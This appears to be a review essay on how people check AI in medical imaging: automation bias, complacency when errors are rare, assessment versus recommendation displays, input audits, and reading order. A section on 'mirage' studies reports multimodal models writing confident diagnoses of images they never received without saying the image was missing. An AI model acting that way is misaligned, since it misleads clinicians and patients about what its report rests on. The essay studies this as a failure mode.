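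Mammography has similar results. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time looking at real lesions. Their sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, though this difference alone was not significant (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

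Randomised trials give stronger evidence because they test AI on real patients. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. AI also increased cancer detection in a large Swedish trial of mammography screening. Sánchez concludes that AI improves detection in the settings studied, but considers the evidence of harm, including the experiments by Dratsch and Taib, preliminary.

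However, early promise in this field has misled people before. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American radiologists widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection, and that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later did not find the expected benefit.

Doing better than people alone is also a weak test of human-AI teams if the AI would have done better by itself. Across the 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$). Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation.

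People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people ($g = -0.54$). In one set of experiments, an AI identified birds with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and people using the AI with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, an AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

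Another reason is that a final reviewer introduces errors as well as fixing them. If a system is right with probability $m$, and a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong outputs but spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, the review raises accuracy only if $c/s$ is greater than $m/(1-m)$. The suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues used were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so $m$ was 70%. If the radiologists' accuracy of about 80% holds for those 28, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% overall, worse than if they had copied every suggestion, and the very experienced ones scored about 71%, barely better than copying.

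As a system improves, a reviewer can spoil a smaller share of its correct outputs before review lowers overall accuracy. If the system is right 97% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, the limit is about 1.2%. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. A service might still accept many needless objections to prevent one missed cancer.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI ($g = -0.35$), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This may favour giving people a particular stage of the pipeline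 over having them redo the AI's whole decision, but the analysis was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### What changes when errors are rare

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. It erred on 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and on 28 of the 60 in Nottingham, and it raised a false alarm on half of the aneurysm scans. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an aid less than about 70% to 75% reliable can be worse than no aid. The AI's reliability was at or below that range in all three experiments, so they are poor evidence of whether a good system helps overall. They are more useful for estimating what happens when a system errs.

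The difference from practice is moderate for false alarms. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 16% of brain scans would have a false alarm in routine use, and Zeng and colleagues' figures for mammography start at 11%. The difference is much larger for misses. The AI missed a cancer in 23% of the Nottingham cases, about 200 times the 0.12% that Zeng and colleagues found at the highest threshold. A radiologist who read 10,000 screening mammograms with Transpara would encounter between 2 and 12 such misses.

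Radiologists encounter misses this rarely mainly because cancer is rare. The AI can still miss a large share of the cancers that do occur. In one Norwegian study in Zeng and colleagues' review, it missed 212 of 957, or more than a fifth.

People miss rare things more often than common ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

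Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how often radiologists missed cancers in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the session, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one.

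The setting changed along with the prevalence, so Evans and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to rarity. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain it, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), which fits the usual explanation that people become less willing to call something a target when targets are rare.

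Two thirds of the Nottingham cases contained cancer, so even the readers' unaided sensitivity of 71% may be higher than they would achieve on such difficult cancers in daily work. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups mostly made fewer errors than individuals. But in one condition, where 10% of cases were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positive cases, and pooling more judgments did not help.

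These studies are about rare targets rather than rare machine errors, but research on automation suggests a similar effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that people detect fewer of a system's failures when the system is more reliable. Even people using unreliable systems detected fewer failures than people who did the task manually. A radiologist who has not seen the AI make a mistake for weeks has much less reason to keep checking than one who sees it make mistakes all afternoon. Catch rates for AI misses are therefore probably lower in routine screening than in the experiments. Experience could instead raise catch rates if radiologists learn where their system tends to fail, and the Nottingham readers had used AI very little.

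A more accurate system can leave fewer errors uncaught even when its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one system makes 1,000 errors and its reviewers catch 40%, while another makes 100 errors on the same cases and its reviewers catch 10%. The first leaves 600 errors and the second leaves 90. But the second system's reviewers do about as much reading to remove 10 errors as the first system's reviewers do to remove 400.

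Errors may also become more common without anyone noticing. In an editorial on the Nottingham study that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases. To test the radiologists as well, a service could adapt the method of Evans and colleagues, who suggest slipping known cases into the normal workload as a routine audit. If some of these were cancers that the AI had missed, the service could measure how often its radiologists catch the AI's errors under normal working conditions.

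## Does it matter whether the machine offers an assessment or a recommendation?

A system can report "suspicious mass in the left breast" and leave the next step to the radiologist, or it can also recommend a biopsy. The radiologist is at the end of the pipeline in both designs but has different work in each. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared the two since about 1990, mostly outside medicine.

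### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the mammogram, the stages could look like this:

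| Stage | What the system could do | What remains for people if automation ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetch the four images and any earlier mammograms, and magnify regions worth a look | Interpret the regions, choose the next step and arrange it |
| Analysing information | Describe a mass as spiculated and estimate the likelihood of cancer | Choose the next step and arrange it |
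| Selecting an action | Recommend a biopsy | Accept or reject the recommendation, and arrange the biopsy |
| Carrying out the action | Book the biopsy | Watch for mistakes and cancel if necessary |

A single stage can also be automated to different degrees. When selecting an action, a system might list the options, recommend one, or carry one out unless someone vetoes it in time.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wrote the model for designers deciding what to automate, so the person does whatever the designer doesn't automate, which is different from checking the machine's work. A radiologist who reads the system's description and chooses between a biopsy and a follow-up scan is doing the third stage, not checking the second.

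NASA slides reduce the four stages to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?". It matters which one the machine answers, because that changes what the person has to decide. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, point out that someone who receives a recommendation must decide whether to comply, so the outcome depends heavily on whether that person trusts the machine the right amount. Someone who receives an assessment still has to work out what to do, and might notice in the process that the assessment makes no sense.

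### Pilots and ice

An experiment with airline pilots compared the two designs. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The control movements for recovering from a wing stall are nearly the opposite of those for a tail stall, so a pilot who is wrong about where the ice is can make the stall worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that gave instructions for responding. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report that each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The displays were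 right 70% of the time.

Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when they were accurate, but pilots who were given wrong information did worse than the unaided group. Wrong information did more harm on the command display and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

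Bragg and colleagues report how often pilots stalled, though they combine the two displays. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. If these rates apply to a similar mix of approaches, an aid that is right with probability $r$ leads to a stall rate of

$$0.18\,r + 0.89\,(1-r).$$

At 70% reliability this is about 39%, worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. The real threshold could be higher, because pilots who rarely saw the aid fail would probably rely on it more.

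This result fits poorly with a figure that Akash and colleagues cite, that aids for acquiring and analysing information can improve on unaided performance even when they are only 70% reliable. The status display may have done much better than the combined figure suggests. But when it was wrong, pilots still did worse than with no aid, so offering only an assessment reduces the harm from errors without removing it.

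Bragg and colleagues also say that a command display might be preferable for a pilot who is about to stall, because the pilot has to act immediately, even at some risk of doing the wrong thing. They favour the status display when there is more time, or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Screening is much closer to the second situation. A few more minutes of thought cost the service money, but they make no difference to a woman with a suspicious mass. By this reasoning, a screening system should stop at the assessment.

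### What 18 experiments found

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. It counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage, did more within a stage, or both. More automation improved performance while the system worked and worsened it when the system failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this pattern to felling trees, where the tallest fall hardest, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

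The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by how well people performed with them. Two systems got different performance ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they tied. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. When only the performance ranks contain ties, it is

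$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N\,(N - T)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs of systems, $C$ the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ the pairs they put in opposite orders, and $T$ the pairs tied on performance. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but about equally well with the other two. Of the three pairs, two agree and one is tied, so $\tau = 2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.82$.

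The correlation between automation and routine performance averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. Nine experiments also measured how well people did the task by hand after the system broke down, and the correlation between automation and this manual performance averaged −0.34. Six experiments compared a system that stopped at analysis with one that also selected an action. In these, the correlations were stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown.

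The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Both experiments used students, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both studies. Onnasch and colleagues also picked out the boundary between analysis and action after checking several factors that might explain the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

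The correlations also don't measure the size of an effect. An experiment that compares two systems can only score −1, 0 or +1, so a small significant difference scores the same as a large one. A real difference scores 0 if the experiment is too small to detect it. The averages therefore mostly show how consistently the experiments found significant differences in one direction.

The meta-analysis has a further limitation as evidence about human checks on AI. Its figures of −0.34 and −0.90 come from complete breakdowns, in which the system stopped and people had to take over, as radiologists would if their software went down and they had to read mammograms unaided. A wrong recommendation from working software is a different kind of failure. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. Across 11 experiments,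 situation awareness had a correlation of only −0.29 with the degree of automation, and the individual results were mixed. The icing experiment is only one experiment, but it is better evidence about wrong recommendations, so it should carry more weight on that question than the meta-analysis.

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people understand a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves. Where taking over by hand is a serious concern, they recommend keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions. Each increase in automation seemed to bring both more benefit and more risk, so they don't identify a safe middle degree.

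### Do the findings apply to experts?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the only four of the 18 experiments that used anyone other than students. The correlations with routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average near zero. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may make useful predictions for simple tasks, but they see little evidence for it in complex work. They also doubt that the ranking method can support the conclusions drawn from it.

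Some objections to levels of automation come from practice. Several airlines tried to define fixed levels for the cockpit and gave up, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes. These are good reasons to doubt that designers can place real systems on a single scale of automation, but they give much less reason to doubt the simpler distinction between telling people what is happening and telling them what to do.

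In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning also tested the model with data from their own experiment, which they had not originally planned for that purpose. Expert operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with software that guided them through test procedures. The experiment compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, operators with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their measured situation awareness was better.

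Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, since the fault was in the valve rather than the software. Software that helps people manage faults should help them when one occurs. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them less involved.

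The point about the valve is the strongest of these. Researchers have to give people wrong advice to learn how they handle it. But a flaw in one study of experts isn't evidence that the effect exists in experts, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the effect carries over to real work. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that changes to the model, some simplifying it and others elaborating it, could address doubts about its use in design.

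The icing experiment deserves more weight in this dispute than it gets. It is the +1 among Jamieson and Skraaning's four studies, but that number covers only the benefit of accurate information. Their table leaves out the harm that wrong commands caused among trained pilots on a realistic task, because the meta-analysis had no entry for it. Wrong output also misleads experienced radiologists. In Dratsch's experiment, even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. That experiment didn't compare assessments with recommendations, though, so it can't show which is safer.

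### Residents and wrong risk estimates

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a breast imaging experiment that measured assessments and management decisions separately. Twenty radiology residents each judged 15 invented cases from text descriptions of the findings, without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant.

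Every case came with an estimated risk of malignancy, supposedly from an AI, and a short interpretation of it. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them. For each case, the resident assigned a BI-RADS category and chose among a biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and annual screening. The researchers grouped the categories into benign, intermediate and malignant for scoring.

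| Residents | Decision | Correct with a suitable estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Years 1 to 3 | Management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | Management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates barely affected senior residents, but junior residents did much worse with them, especially in malignant cases, where the share of correct management decisions fell from 92% to 48%. The junior residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5, against 4 for the suitable ones, but they often chose the wrong management anyway.

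Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that wrong AI estimates affect management more than assessment. When residents had chosen the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3%.

These two percentages are inconsistent with the paper's totals. When the estimates were wrong, residents chose the right category in 93 of 150 answers and the right management in 101. Answers with only the management right must therefore outnumber answers with only the category right by eight. The percentages instead show more answers with only the category right, so at least one of them must be wrong or measure something other than what the paper describes.

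The overall falls in accuracy are safer evidence. Across all residents, correct management fell from 84.0% to 67.3% and correct categories from 72.7% to 62.0%. The fall in management was larger, and among junior residents this held for all three kinds of case. But the gap is only nine answers out of 150, and the paper doesn't test whether it is due to chance. With a suitable estimate, junior residents also put only 44% of malignant cases in the right group, which left less room for a fall.

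Nobody judged the cases without an estimate, so part of each fall may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. The residents also answered an online form unsupervised, with no time limit and no patient. The experiment still suggests that an AI can change what junior doctors do by giving them a number. The risk estimate was an assessment, and it affected their choice of management, although the interpretation beside it may have hinted at a next step.

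### When the assessment implies the action

In mammography, an assessment is unusually close to a recommendation. Each BI-RADS category has a standard next step, so a radiologist who sees "category 4" knows that the result implies a biopsy, even if the screen doesn't mention one. A risk estimate isn't much more neutral, since any likelihood of cancer from 2% up also implies a biopsy.

A system that left the decision to the radiologist would have to stop earlier. It could mark a region and describe it as "mass, irregular, spiculated", then let the radiologist choose the category. The radiologist would have to connect the description to a conclusion and might reject a description that didn't fit the image. This should help most with borderline findings, where choosing between a biopsy and a six-month follow-up takes judgement. Once the category is chosen, finding the next step is usually little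 more than looking it up, and a person who only does that will catch few errors.

When the machine misses a cancer, it hardly matters whether it offers an assessment or a recommendation. A radiologist who believes the assessment "no suspicious finding" will return the patient to routine screening whether or not the machine recommends it. Leaving out the recommendation gives the radiologist no new reason to search the image again.

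## What does checking the raw input catch?

A person can also check the image before the system has described anything. They can read the whole image, which duplicates the system's job, or do a narrower audit. The auditor checks that the right image is present, complete, current and good enough to judge, but doesn't have to decide whether the woman has cancer. Software can do part of the audit.

| Failure | Example | Can software screen for it? |
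|---|---|---|
| No image | An upload fails | Yes, by counting the images the model received |
| Incomplete set | One of the four mammogram views is missing | Yes, if the files label each view |
| Old image | The file is from the last screening round | Yes, from the date in the file |
| Wrong patient | A clerk attaches another woman's images | Partly, by comparing the names in the file and the record |
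| Poor quality | The image is blurred or too dark | Partly, but it may reject usable images |
| Unrepresentative image | An ultrasound frame shows an uninformative slice of a lump | Only with difficulty |

A name check won't catch the mistake if someone typed the wrong name when taking the image, because the file and the record will match. The auditor would have to notice that the breasts don't look like those in the woman's earlier mammograms. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that many people have several thyroid nodules (lumps), so a system could combine an ultrasound image of one nodule with a cell sample from another, even when both come from the right patient.

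### When no image arrives

Multimodal models often don't report that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any images. They used GPT-5 to classify the answers, counting an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

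On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

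In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the experiment imitates a failed upload fairly well if the software still reports an attachment, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a user forgets the image.

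These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do this less often. But the problem had not disappeared by late 2026, when GPT-6 Astra described the flood picture it never received.

A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether it was based on a real image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and descriptions of missing ones, though they judged this from the texts and didn't test doctors. Even a doctor who could spot some invented descriptions couldn't tell whether "no acute abnormality" was invented, because it is also the normal result for a healthy patient.

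Opening the image catches only some of the reports that a model invents when an upload fails. A radiologist who looks at a normal brain scan will probably reject an invented stroke. But if the model invents a normal report and the patient is healthy, the report matches the image and nobody learns that the upload failed. The radiologist's screen shows the hospital's copy of the image, so seeing it there doesn't show that the model received it. The audit has to cover what reached the model, and software can do that by counting the images in each request and stopping if the number is wrong.

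### Images that the software rejects

A system can also refuse to judge a poor image. This is safer than inventing a result, but it has drawbacks, as Google found when it introduced an AI system in Thailand to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months, watching nurses photograph patients' eyes and interviewing them.

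Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses had been sending eye photographs to specialists elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's AI could in principle return a result within ten minutes. Google's team had designed it to reject images below a quality threshold to keep its results accurate. The nurses worked fast, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

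Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and some believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes. Slow internet added delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

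Such rejections could overwhelm a national programme. The health ministry wanted to screen about 2.7 million people a year, or 60% of those with diabetes. If a fifth of them had to see a specialist only because of poor image quality, that would add 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for each specialist.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that clinics with few resources could not always produce images that met the model's quality threshold. With a lower threshold, clinics would send fewer people away, but the model would classify more images in which a blur or shadow might hide disease.

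The researchers eased this problem by having eye specialists review rejected images together with the patients' medical records, instead of automatically referring every patient with a rejected image. The specialists only had to look at the images that the software had rejected, and some patients avoided an unnecessary journey. Better lighting might have helped more, since it would have prevented some of the bad images. Checking early also helps, because a nurse who sees a blurred photograph while the patient is still in the chair can take another in a minute or so. If the blur is discovered a week later, the patient has to come back.

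The project continued despite the clinics' difficulties. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists re-reading every image for safety. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, unusable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people travelled because of an unusable image. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

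### Twenty operators and five patients

An image can pass every quality check and still lead the system to the wrong answer. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei et al., 2025), 20 people scanned the same five patients, one of whom had cancer. The operators were eight medical students, three first-year trainees in ear, nose and throat medicine, and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. Each operator had ten minutes per patient, froze the frame that seemed to show the nodule best, and ran S-Detect, a commercial AI program, on it. The program labelled the nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant".

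Across five patients, S-Detect was right in 71.3% of cases on average, below the 80% it would have scored by calling every nodule benign. Its accuracy ranged from 40% (two correct answers) to 100%, depending on the operator. The program recognised the cancer in only 15% of scans.

The range of scores doesn't show that some operators were much better than others at producing images for the AI. S-Detect was right in 100% of scans for two of the patients, and in 90%, 55% and 15% for the other three. Of 20 operators with exactly these chances, about one would score 40% and one or two would score 100%. Experience made no significant difference either. S-Detect averaged 74.4% on the students' scans and 72.2% on the senior trainees', although experts rated the senior trainees' scanning skills far higher.

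The results show that S-Detect can give opposite answers about the same nodule. Edström and colleagues think the most likely cause is the choice of frame, since the program analyses a single slice through the nodule. They did not test this separately, and the operators also selected the region to analyse, which may have contributed. But the explanation fits earlier studies of the breast version of S-Detect, in which it gave inconsistent diagnoses for two slices of the same lump in 12% to 18% of cases.

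An auditor who received one of these frames would probably have approved it, because it showed the right patient and the right nodule. The auditor would have needed to see the other slices to know that a different one would have changed the answer. A service could instead run the program on several frames and have a person look again when the answers differ. Li and Wang describe newer systems that analyse multiple images or video from one examination, which is closer to how people read ultrasound.

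The AI's answers didn't improve the operators' decisions either. The operators rated each nodule before and after seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers derived a biopsy decision from each rating. These decisions were right in about 70% of cases before and 69% after. Eleven decisions changed, four for the better and seven for the worse, which is too few to show that the AI did harm. The experiment included only one cancer, so the 15% doesn't estimate how often S-Detect finds thyroid cancer in general.

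People and models also differ in which images they handle well. Li and Wang review an experiment in which a model classified cells from the same 100 microscope slides, photographed once with a scanner and once with a smartphone. Its area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.978 with the scanner and 0.895 with the phone. Training with varied colours raised the phone result to 0.960. An auditor who could recognise the cells in both sets of images might have had no reason to reject the phone images, so an organisation needs to test its model on images from the equipment it uses.

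### Sound images and hidden cues

Checking the raw input can't catch a model's misreading of an image that has nothing wrong with it, and such misreadings made up most of the errors in the studies of everyday images. Finding them takes an independent reading of the image or a comparison of the system's description with it.

Checking the raw input also can't reveal when a model reaches its answer without using the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image understanding, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 61.5% of the questions on a microscopy test with the images and 44% without, so it kept about 71% of its accuracy. Part of this is luck, since the questions were multiple choice, but random guessing among five options would score only about 20%.

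Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, and others could be answered from general medical knowledge. But the wording of the questions also contained cues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which could not process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

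People can't easily find such cues by reading the questions. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and remove the questions it gets right. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when researchers gave it these instructions than when they left out the image without saying so. They infer that the model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image. The instruction to guess may also have changed its answers in other ways, so the text-only model is better evidence that the patterns exist.

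Test questions probably contain more of these patterns than real hospital requests do, but a request can also give the answer away, for instance by mentioning what the referring doctor suspects. A model that relied on such hints would do well on typical patients and fail on those whose image contradicts the request. An auditor would see a sharp, complete image of the right patient and approve it.

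Software can test for this by removing the image and checking whether the answers change. One unchanged answer is weak evidence, because a model might correctly call a healthy scan normal with or without seeing it. If the answers barely change over many cases, that is strong evidence that the model is ignoring the images. Asadi and colleagues report that, in a companion study of heart imaging, a system that made such comparisons before answering produced no mirages and lost no accuracy.

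### Knowing the question before looking

How much people notice in an image also depends on whether they know what to look for. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 153 people on 960 questions about images, taken from ten existing benchmarks. They varied how long people saw the image and whether the question came before it or only afterwards. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The 100 people in the main online experiment answered this share correctly:

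| | Question only after the image | Question also before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Knowing the question first added 5.2 points when people controlled the viewing time, but only 1.8 points when they just glimpsed the image. Someone auditing images should therefore know what the system has to determine from them. For example, an auditor should be asked "Is this mammogram sharp enough to show calcium specks?" rather than "Is this mammogram all right?" The benefit may be smaller in practice, because people who got the question late had to answer from memory, while an auditor can look at the image again.

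People also missed things that models found. Each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when people read the question first and had no time limit. For the eleven stronger models that read image and question together, three benchmarks supplied 76% of these questions but only 30% of all questions. Kang and colleagues suggest that the targets were too small to see, since the images filled a fixed part of the screen and people could not zoom in. On one of the three benchmarks, which tests searching for details in large images, people scored 60.6%, whereas its developers had reported 98.95% for people under different conditions.

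A person who checks a system's work at low magnification could therefore mistake a correct observation for an invented one. If a system marks a cluster of calcium specks that the radiologist doesn't see, the radiologist should enlarge the original image before deleting the mark.

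## Should a person read the image before seeing the machine's answer?

Someone has to read the image to find a mass the system overlooked, and the service has to decide whether this person sees the machine's answer before, during or after the reading.

### Three orders

In a machine-first order, the radiologist sees the system's answer before opening the image, as in Kim's aneurysm experiment. The answer and the image can also appear together. In a person-first order, the software hides the answer until the radiologist has recorded a reading, which they may then revise. Researchers often call any arrangement "AI-first" if people see the answer before they decide, so most experiments compare this broader category with the person-first order.

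A person who reads the image first adds a second source of perception. Suppose a system misses 20 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone also misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, the radiologist finds 16 of the 20 cancers the system missed, leaving only 4 that both miss. If the radiologist reviews only what the system has marked, all 20 are missed.

In practice, human readers and AI miss some of the same cancers, because some are hard for everyone to detect. According to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, a referee who settles disagreements can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't make the same ones. The overlap was modest in the Nottingham experiment, where readers working alone found most of the cancers the AI had missed.

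A person's answer can also influence the machine's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had some physicians paste the case and their own diagnoses into an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. A service that wants two independent opinions should run the model without the person's reading.

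### Dog X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show the AI's answer with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record provisional diagnoses before they could reveal the AI's output.

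Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's for 91% of findings when they saw the image and the AI's answer together, and for 89% when they read the image first. Most of the effect is hard to see in these figures because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, and a radiologist who marked everything absent would also have matched it 89% of the time. Of the findings the AI flagged, radiologists marked 71% present when they saw both together and 65% when they read the image first.

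Findings near the 60% confidence threshold give better evidence that the flag itself swayed people. When radiologists saw the X-rays and flags together, they marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. When they read the X-rays first, they marked 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. Few of them changed anything after seeing the flags, so most of that 15-point rise must come from the X-rays themselves. That leaves about 13 of the 28 points for the flag.

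Participants who read the image before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, participants who read first were less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). With so few participants, neither difference is reliable on its own.

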